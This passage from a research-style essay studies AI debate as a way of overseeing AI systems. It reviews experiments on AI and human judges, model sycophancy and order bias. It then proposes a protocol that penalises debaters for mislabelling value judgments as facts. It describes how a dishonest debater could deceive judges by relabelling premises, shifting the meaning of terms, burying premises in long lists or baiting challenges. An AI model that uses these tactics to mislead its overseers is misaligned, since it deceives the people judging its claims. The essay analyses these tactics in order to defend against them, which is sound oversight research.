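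The forum study also compared what models find persuasive with what persuades people. Eight models judged whether each reply to a post would change the poster's mind, and the researchers compared these judgments with what the posters had said. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise or a reference to an authority, and less to emotion. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility persuaded the posters 57% of the time, while the models judged them persuasive 66% of the time. The study has little evidence on credibility by itself, because only 0.2% of replies relied on it alone.

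"Science shows" is an appeal to authority, so an AI judge may be more easily taken in by it than a person would be.

The instructions changed the kind of mistakes the models made more than the number. When the researchers told Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to answer as the poster, it wrongly accepted the reply in 37.6% of all cases and wrongly rejected it in 8.0%. When they told it to answer as an outside observer, it wrongly accepted the reply in 8.6% and wrongly rejected it in 38.2%. A designer who finds an AI judge too easily persuaded could make it stricter with a few words of instruction, but should check whether it now rejects good challenges.

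AI judges have no party to support, but they may adopt the views of whoever is asking. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that when users stated a political opinion, the share of answers that left out the other side's facts rose from 9% to 28%. The share rose to 20% when users revealed only their political identity, and those answers still looked balanced. A designer should therefore keep the user's opinions and politics out of the AI judge's instructions.

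Another weakness is directly relevant to mixed premises. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) wrote 697 scenarios about pairs of people who had identical qualifications but differed in race, gender or other characteristics. They asked six models which person was likely to get, say, a job interview, and separately which person should get it. The first question calls for a forecast, which research on discrimination can inform, while the second calls for a value judgment.

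Claude Sonnet 4.6 best distinguished what should happen from what was likely. It treated the two candidates equally 55 percentage points more often when asked the first question than when asked the second. GPT-5.5 treated them equally 14 points less often when asked what should happen, although the difference nearly disappeared when it wasn't told to pick one person. A model that predicts equal treatment because it would be fair has used a value judgment to answer a factual question. Equal treatment can also be a sensible prediction when the candidates are identical, so the experiment doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 made this mistake. But a designer should check for it before asking a model to split premises that mix facts and values.

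When the models had to choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first. An AI judge should therefore read each debate twice, with the speakers in opposite orders, and the designer should distrust any label that changes between readings.

### People and models as judges of disputed facts

After labelling a premise as factual, the judge still has to decide whether it is true. Confident wording can make this harder for models. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4o made more mistakes when checking claims worded as facts than claims worded as opinions.

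Two sets of experiments compare people and models as judges of debates about disputed claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited 34 people who held mainstream views of the disease and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments used debates about little-known science and technology. Both scored judges only on factual questions, and neither asked them to label a premise.

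| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19 claims** | | |
| People | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs | not reported | 78.5% |
| **Little-known science and technology** | | |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

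Debate helped people in both experiments. In the COVID-19 study, mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points, so strong prior beliefs didn't prevent people from learning from a debate. The models' results varied. On the science questions, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not statistically significant.

Even so, the larger models ended up well ahead of the people on the science questions. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debate could add little. The models would lose this advantage on the questions debate is meant for, whose answers no judge knows.

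The researchers also gave some AI judges false beliefs about a topic to see whether debate would correct them. After debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. An AI judge that starts out believing that 1 in a million is a scientific standard may also keep believing it after a good challenge. The comparison is loose because the researchers had told these judges what to believe.

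### Which judge for which premise

A strong language model is usually better than a person at checking a factual premise, if it can look things up. It has broader factual knowledge than most people and no financial stake that would make a fact unwelcome. Its confident answers still need to be checked against sources, and a small model could do worse than a person.

People should decide the value premises, however accurate their judgments are, because they have to live with the result. A model could only predict how much cancer risk the town's residents would accept. *IssueBench* (2025) also found that the models it tested were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 political issues, so letting a model decide value premises could favour one side without anyone having chosen to.

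It is harder to decide who should judge the label, because neither people nor models have a good record at it. But they seem to make different mistakes, which is a reason to use both. Suppose a person and a model each notice 40% of hidden value premises. If their misses are independent, together they will notice 64%. In the earlier example with a 20-point penalty, mislabelling stopped benefiting the debater once the detection rate passed 50%, so using both judges would deter it, although neither would alone.

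If both judges overlook the same premises, however, the share they miss stays at 40%. Using two judges also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 20% of honest factual premises and their errors are independent, together they would flag 36%. An objection from only one judge should therefore make the debater explain the premise, but should not make the debater lose.

In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o and the human judges reached the same verdict 67.9% of the time, and each was right about 70% of the time, so both were wrong on about 14% of the claims. When they agreed, they were right about 79% of the time, and when they disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Disagreement between a person and a model is therefore a useful sign that a claim needs another look. The pattern might be different for labels, since the study tested verdicts on facts.

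Panel members should give their labels separately before discussing them. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy after a debate reached 62.5%, or 65.3% when they gave confident judges more weight. Discussion after the debate did not improve the human groups' accuracy. When people discussed the question with two AI models, their accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

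Discussion can make judges less accurate when they are all copies of the same model. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When these panels didn't have to agree, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). In panels of seven that mixed models from different companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed panels different personas, so the mix of models may not explain the whole gain.

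The people on a panel should differ in politics for a similar reason. Two judges from the same party are likely to mistake the same opinions for facts. Judges from opposing parties will tend to disagree about those statements, so the designer can use their disagreements to find them. For the water debate, a panel might consist of two residents who want different limits and two models from different companies. Each would independently label the statement "the safe level is 0.5", and if any of them found a value premise in it, the debater would have to restate the claim. The models could then check the cancer figures, and the residents would decide how much risk to accept.

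## Declaring, challenging and penalising labels during the debate

Judges need a way to respond when they notice a false label. Agreeing on a list of factual claims before the debate helps, but debaters introduce new premises as they argue and can mislabel those too. The protocol proposed below requires debaters to label premises as they introduce them and gives opponents a reason to challenge false labels. Researchers have built or tried several of its parts, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

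### The protocol

1. With each speech, the debater lists every premise its argument needs and labels each one as factual or value. It must split mixed premises. If the argument depends on a premise that isn't on the list, the argument fails until the debater adds it.
2. The opponent may question the debater about what its terms mean.
3. The opponent may challenge any label by naming the correct one and giving a one-sentence reason.
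4. The debater defends the label or corrects it.
5. The judge rules on the label alone, without considering whether the premise is true or attractive. If the wording is too unclear to classify, nobody pays and the debater rewrites the premise.
6. The loser of the challenge pays the winner. A debater who mislabelled a premise pays a penalty, even if it corrects the label once challenged. An opponent whose challenge fails pays a smaller fee.
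7. The judge checks a random sample of the labels that nobody challenged.
8. The judge decides the debate using the corrected labels.

A penalty comes out of the reward that trains the debater and goes to its opponent. If the winner of the debate receives 1 and the loser 0, a penalty of 0.3 lowers a debater's expected reward as much as a 30-percentage-point drop in its chance of winning. Because the opponent gains what the debater loses, the debate stays zero-sum, and the two debaters can't both gain by ignoring each other's false labels. A debater isn't penalised for an honestly labelled value premise, however controversial. Similarly, under Wagner's proposal for the courts, agencies that admitted their policy choices would receive deference.

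A short exchange about the town's water might go as follows. The first debater wants a limit of 0.5 micrograms per litre and the second wants 5.

| Premise and declared label | Challenge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| First debater: "A lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million is unsafe." (factual) | Two people who accept every study could still disagree about this. | Upheld. It is a value premise, and the first debater pays the penalty. |
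| Second debater: "How many cancers a limit of 5 would cause depends on how cautious you are." (value) | A cautious person and a bold one would count the same cancers. | Upheld. It is a factual premise, and the second debater pays the penalty. |
| Second debater: "A limit of 0.5 would cost the average household between $200 and $300 a year." (factual) | Whether people can afford that is a value judgment. | Rejected. The premise gives a cost and doesn't say whether it is affordable. The first debater pays the fee. |

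After the rulings, the first debater can still argue that the town should accept no more than 1 in a million. The second debater is worse off because its premise turns out to be a false factual claim.

### Holding a debater to one meaning

A debater can get around a ruling by changing what its words mean. Suppose it labels "0.5 is the safe level" as factual. When challenged, it says that "safe" means adding a risk of no more than 1 in a million. Under that definition, the premise is factual and true. Two speeches later, it concludes that the town should obviously adopt the safe level, which follows only if "safe" means acceptable.

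In 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the same trick in debates between people about physics puzzles. In their simplest illustration, a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are actually four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If the opponent attacks the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent attacks the second, 5 and 7. Each count is correct on its own if "between" includes the endpoints, but adding them counts 5 twice.

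The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what happened afterwards. Here the opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second count is wrong. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the debater can't add the counts together. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

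In the water debate, the opponent could ask a copy of the debater from the first speech whether "safe" describes the size of the risk or means that the risk is acceptable. If it describes the size, the argument needs another premise to support a recommended limit. If it means the risk is acceptable, the debater should have labelled the claim "value". The questioning happens outside the debate and the opponent quotes only the answers it needs, so exposing a false label takes fewer words in the debate.

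Designers can copy an AI system but not a person, so the team needed substitutes for a copy when people debated. One was to wait until a debater had committed to a meaning, then go back to an earlier round and replay the debate from there. Another, which they hadn't tested, was to keep a teammate out of the room and see whether the teammate's answers matched the debater's. The team had the impression that cross-examination helped in several practice debates, but they didn't measure its effect. In the mathematical version of debate, cross-examination extends what a judge with limited time can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proposed solutions take exponentially long to check.

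Cross-examination can also go wrong if a debater gives evasive answers, or if an opponent asks something so obscure that even honest copies disagree. The judge should therefore count a contradiction only if it affects the argument. The team also told judges to accept any claim both debaters agreed on, assuming that at least one of them was honest. That rule is unsafe for value premises, because two honest debaters may share a value that the town's residents reject.

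### A framework that records assumptions

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, the nearest existing system to the first step of the protocol. Each AI agent in CHAL keeps a record of its position, with separate entries for definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. Each entry has a strength between 0 and 1, and no claim can be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on. If an opponent discredits a definition, every claim that relies on it weakens too. Agents also record the best arguments against their own position and the questions they can't answer.

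But CHAL doesn't separate value assumptions from factual ones. An agent must classify each assumption as foundational (a definition or logical axiom), empirical (accepted because of evidence), methodological (adopted for the analysis) or scoping (setting the limits of the inquiry). The premise that the town should accept a risk of 1 in a million could go under "foundational" or "methodological", and a judge couldn't tell from either label that it was a value choice. Every claim must also come with a prediction that could turn out false. That requirement suits "a limit of 0.5 would prevent nine cancers" but not "the town should adopt a limit of 0.5".

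The framework lets agents argue that an assumption has the wrong type, or that factual premises don't justify a conclusion about what ought to happen. Giovannelli and Kent explain that, without types, an agent could mislabel a premise to avoid the appropriate kind of attack and nobody could detect it. Their counts group all attacks into three broad kinds, so they don't show how often agents disputed a type. A designer could adapt the framework by adding a fifth type for value assumptions and dropping the prediction requirement for claims about what people should do.

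One debate shows why an agent should declare the label in advance. An agent arguing as an empiricist defined a statement about the physical world as meaningful only if somebody could test it. Its opponent objected that nobody could test the definition either. The agent replied that the definition was a normative rule, not a factual claim, and so didn't need testing. The adjudicator, another AI model that rules on each challenge, rejected this defence because the agent hadn't said so in its original definition. If the agent had labelled the rule as normative from the start, the two sides could have debated whether it was a good rule.

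### When the judge's values decide a factual question

CHAL also makes the adjudicator's values an explicit setting. The designer chooses the standards and weights for logic and ethics. The adjudicator scores each side from 0 to 1 on both and combines the scores using those weights. A side wins the exchange if its combined score is higher by a set margin. Otherwise the exchange stays unresolved.

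Giovannelli and Kent tested this setting by having an Empiricist agent debate whether free will exists with a Supernaturalist agent, which also accepts faith as a source of knowledge. They ran ten five-round debates for each version of the adjudicator, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. The ethical standard was Kantian, which gives great weight to people's autonomy.

| What the adjudicator scored | Debates the Empiricist won | Debates the Supernaturalist won | Challenges upheld | Exchanges unresolved |
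|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 58.6% | 7.8% |
| Logic and ethics equally | 10 | 0 | 63.7% | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 13.5% | 73.2% |

The wins in the last row add up to 11, presumably because one debate was a tie. Most exchanges in that row stayed unresolved because the agents argued about evidence and logic, which the adjudicator could not settle on ethical grounds. When the adjudicator ruled, it tended to favour the Supernaturalist, since Kantian ethics treats free choice as the basis of morality.

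Whether human decisions are predetermined is a factual question, though a very hard one, and we can't answer it by preferring autonomy. Yet the ethics score affected the answer even when logic and ethics had equal weight. In one exchange, the agents disagreed about whether the unexplained variation in some brain recordings was only measurement error. The adjudicator gave the Empiricist 0.8 for logic and the challenger 0.6, and said the Empiricist had dealt with the objection. But it gave the Empiricist 0.3 for ethics, for denying free will, and the challenger 0.5. Both averaged 0.55, so the exchange stayed unresolved. In another exchange, the adjudicator accepted brain stimulation experiments as an answer to a challenge but upheld the challenge anyway, partly on ethical grounds.

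Giovannelli and Kent present this as intended, because they want to study how values shape conclusions. A designer who wants to separate facts from values should instead apply the ethics score only to value premises. For the same reason, the judge in the protocol rules on the label before considering the premise.

Stating the adjudicator's values doesn't make its rulings predictable, either. Two of the ethics-only debates included the same assumption, that moral responsibility implies free will, and nearly the same challenge to it. The adjudicator scored the challenger 0.3 and the defender 0.8 in one debate, and the reverse in the other. It emphasised a different part of Kant's ethics each time.

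These results come from a single question and an older model. The agents began each set of debates with the same beliefs, but their later arguments differed, so the wins don't show how three adjudicators would have judged identical transcripts. Giovannelli and Kent also ran one debate each on whether AI should have rights and whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, but single runs can't establish how well the framework handles value questions.

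### How large the penalty should be

Suppose a debate contains 20 premises, 4 of them mislabelled. The judge catches 80% of the false labels it examines and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. If it examines every label, it catches 3.2 of the 4 mislabelled premises on average and wrongly flags 1.6 of the other 16, so a third of its flags are wrong.

If the judge examines only the labels that the opponent challenges, it wrongly flags fewer honest labels but misses more false ones. Suppose the opponent challenges two of the four mislabelled premises and two of the honest ones. The judge then catches 1.6 of the four mislabelled premises on average, a detection rate of 0.4.

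The penalty for detected false labels has to outweigh the gain from undetected ones. In the earlier example, a debater won 50% of the time with an honest label and 70% with a false one that nobody noticed. At a detection rate of 0.4, a false label raises the chance of winning by 0.2 with probability 0.6, an average gain of 0.12. The penalty applies with probability 0.4, so it must exceed 0.12 ÷ 0.4, or 0.3.

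| | Judge examines every label | Judge examines challenged labels only | Judge also examines a random quarter of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled premises caught, out of 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Honest premises wrongly flagged, out of 16 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Share of flags that are false | 33% | 11% | 22% |
| Penalty must exceed | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

These thresholds are slightly too low because they ignore the penalties that honest debaters sometimes receive by mistake. Examining every label allows a much smaller penalty, but an honest debater with ten premises then has a 65% chance of having at least one label wrongly flagged. Each extra premise adds to this risk, which gives debaters a reason to leave premises off their lists. Checking a random quarter of the unchallenged labels is a reasonable compromise if judges have the time.

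A large penalty also does more damage when the judge is wrong. A debater penalised 0.35 for each of two false flags would lose most of what it could gain by winning. The designer could cap the total penalty, but a debater that had reached the cap could mislabel more premises without further penalty. It is better to improve the detection rate and keep the penalty low.

### False challenges and long lists

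The fee for a failed challenge should discourage careless accusations without deterring justified ones. Suppose the penalty for a false label is 0.35. Exposing one is worth 0.55 to the opponent, who receives the penalty and removes the 0.2 advantage that the label gave. If the label is honest, a challenge succeeds only 10% of the time, and the opponent then gains 0.35. The opponent should challenge when its expected gain exceeds the expected fee, so a larger fee means it must be more confident that the label is false.

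| Fee for a failed challenge | How likely the label must be false for a challenge to pay |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.15 | 20% |
| 0.35 | 43% |

One in five premises is mislabelled in this example, so an opponent would gain by challenging everything if the fee were much below 0.15. If the fee equalled the penalty, an opponent that was 40% sure that a premise was mislabelled would stay silent. A fee of about 0.2 would be a sensible starting point. CHAL's scoring is similarly lopsided. An agent gains 1 point for a successful challenge and loses half a point for a failed one, so challenging raises its score on average if the chance of success is above one in three. But CHAL uses these scores to measure performance, not to train the agents.

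A debater could bait its opponent into a challenge, and collect the fee, by wording a factual premise so that it looks like a value judgment, as in "rain is good for plants". The opponent can protect itself by asking what "good" means before challenging the premise. The judge can also rule that the wording is unclear, in which case the debater collects no fee.

Debaters could also hide a mislabelled premise in a long list. Suppose the opponent has time to examine only ten labels, picked at random. If the list has 20 premises, the opponent examines half of them, and the detection rate is 0.4 with the same judge. If the list has 100, the rate falls to 0.08, and the penalty would have to exceed 2.3, more than twice the reward for winning the whole debate. The designer should therefore limit the number of premises. Debaters may then try to pack several premises into one sentence, so the judge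 should treat a premise that needs two labels as a failure to split it.

### Values that both sides share

Neither the fee nor the penalty helps when both debaters depend on the same hidden value judgment, as when the two defending limits of 0.5 and 0.25 both treated 1 in a million as a scientific standard. The random check is then the only safeguard left. If the judge examines a quarter of the unchallenged labels and recognises 80% of the false ones, it will catch a shared value premise only 20% of the time, and less often if it shares the value too.

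A third debater with different values might help. Giovannelli and Kent added a Phenomenologist, who treats first-person experience as a basic source of knowledge, to their debates between the Empiricist and the Supernaturalist. The Empiricist's rate of successful defence fell from 35.4% to 26.6%, and the Supernaturalist's from 13.5% to 11.1%. All three agents' final positions also varied less from one debate to the next. The Phenomenologist seems to have made both original agents' positions harder to defend, though the results don't show whether it attacked assumptions they shared.

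Adding a third debater raised the number of exchanges the adjudicator had to rule on from about 50 per debate to about 150. A designer could instead give the third agent only the task of challenging value premises that the other two have labelled as factual. It should collect the penalty when a challenge succeeds and lose the fee when one fails, but have no stake in who wins the debate. The two debaters would no longer be in a strictly zero-sum game with each other, so the designer would need to check that they still had enough reason to make their own challenges.

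### Facebook's exemption for opinion

If value premises are exempt from fact-checking, a debater can protect a false factual claim by labelling it as a value judgment. Facebook had this problem with its exemption for opinion.

In August 2019 the conservative Washington Examiner published an opinion article saying that climate models had greatly exaggerated global warming. Science Feedback, one of the outside organisations that checked posts for Facebook, asked five scientists to review the article, and they rated it false. According to Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers*, the article compared actual temperatures with models that had assumed more carbon pollution than the world produced. The CO2 Coalition, a group that says more carbon dioxide is good for the planet, complained to Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, that the rating reflected "simple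 differences of opinion". In September, Facebook removed the rating because it considered the article opinion.

Waldman (2020), in *How CO2 boosters’ op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers*, reports that the "false" rating had stopped the CO2 Coalition from advertising on Facebook. Once the new label replaced that rating, the group bought advertisements again, and Facebook displayed them more than 50,000 times. The group expected that it and others who reject mainstream climate science could now share similar material as opinion. It said that a "conservative" employee had intervened on its behalf, which Facebook denied.

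The scope of the exemption was unclear even to the people applying it. A Facebook spokesman told reporters in July 2020 that opinion had been exempt since 2016, and the NZ Herald reports that the company, not the fact-checkers, decided what counted as opinion. But Popular Information found that the published rules exempted only original posts by politicians. Many fact-checkers had still assumed that they were not supposed to check opinion, according to Poynter (2020).

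Andrew Dessler, one of the five scientists, drew a better distinction. He told Popular Information that "we shouldn't do anything about climate change" is a policy choice that needs no fact-check, whereas the past accuracy of climate models is a scientific matter. The article made a factual claim about the models, even though a newspaper had printed it as opinion.

Facebook partly closed the loophole in August 2020, when it said that calling something opinion wasn't meant to give false information "a free pass". It kept the exemption for "clear opinion content", as The Verge's *Facebook tells Elizabeth Warren it has two different standards for climate fact-checking* (2020) reports. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* also exempts opinion, but says that fact-checkers may rate content presented as opinion if it rests on false information. This resembles the Supreme Court's treatment of opinions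 that imply false facts. Under Meta's rule, however, somebody still has to decide whether a whole article counts as opinion. The protocol avoids this problem by labelling each premise separately, so a value label protects only the value premise. The judge should also check any factual claim the label doesn't cover, whether or not the opponent asks.

Meta dropped professional fact-checking in the United States in January 2025, according to Yaktu's *Meta teste les notes d’utilisateurs dans 16 pays d’Amérique latine* (2026). In its place, volunteers write Community Notes, which appear under a post if enough contributors with differing views rate them helpful. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed 6,519 notes from the month before the US midterm elections. Some corrected politicians' false claims, but many offered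 opinions or unnecessary context instead. People with different views can evidently agree that a note is helpful even if it doesn't check a fact. A panel of judges should therefore answer a specific question about the label rather than say whether they found the premise useful.

Professional fact-checking continues in other countries but may not last in all of them. The Straits Times reported in *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) that in September 2026 Meta was testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement, and that its oversight board had urged it to keep the fact-checkers as well.

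### Auditing the judge with paired transcripts

The right penalty depends on how much an unnoticed false label helps a debater. The 20-point advantage used above is invented, but a designer can measure the real one by showing judges two versions of a debate that differ only in the label. In the original, a debater says, "Science shows that the town should accept no more than 1 in a million." In the other version, the debater says, "We believe that the town should accept no more than 1 in a million."

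Each human judge should read only one version, chosen at random, because nobody can forget the first version before reading the second. An AI judge can read both in separate sessions. If 70% of judges side with the debater after reading the original and 50% after reading the relabelled version, the false label raised the debater's support by 20 percentage points. The designer would need about 90 judges for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% would take nearly 400 for each version. An AI judge should also read the unchanged transcript several times, since some of its verdicts may vary by chance.

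Labels may affect judges just by attracting attention. A third version can test this by adding an equally noticeable label to a factual premise, such as "We have measured that each microgram adds a risk of 2 in a million." If this changes as many verdicts as labelling the value judgment does, judges are reacting to labels in general rather than to learning that a premise is a value judgment. The designer can run the same audit on a fact passed off as a value judgment, by replacing "the number of cancers depends on how cautious you are" with an admission that the limit would cause ten cancers per million people.

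If both debaters rely on the hidden value judgment, correcting its label may not change the verdict. Learning that 1 in a million is a choice gives judges no new reason to prefer a limit of 0.25 to one of 0.5. Auditors should therefore also ask judges what limit they would set if they could choose any number. If readers of the original version stay between 0.25 and 0.5 while readers of the relabelled version suggest 2 or 5, the false label kept judges from considering higher limits.

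Designers should repeat the audit as training continues and report the results separately for each kind of premise, because debaters will switch to whichever false labels the judges still miss.
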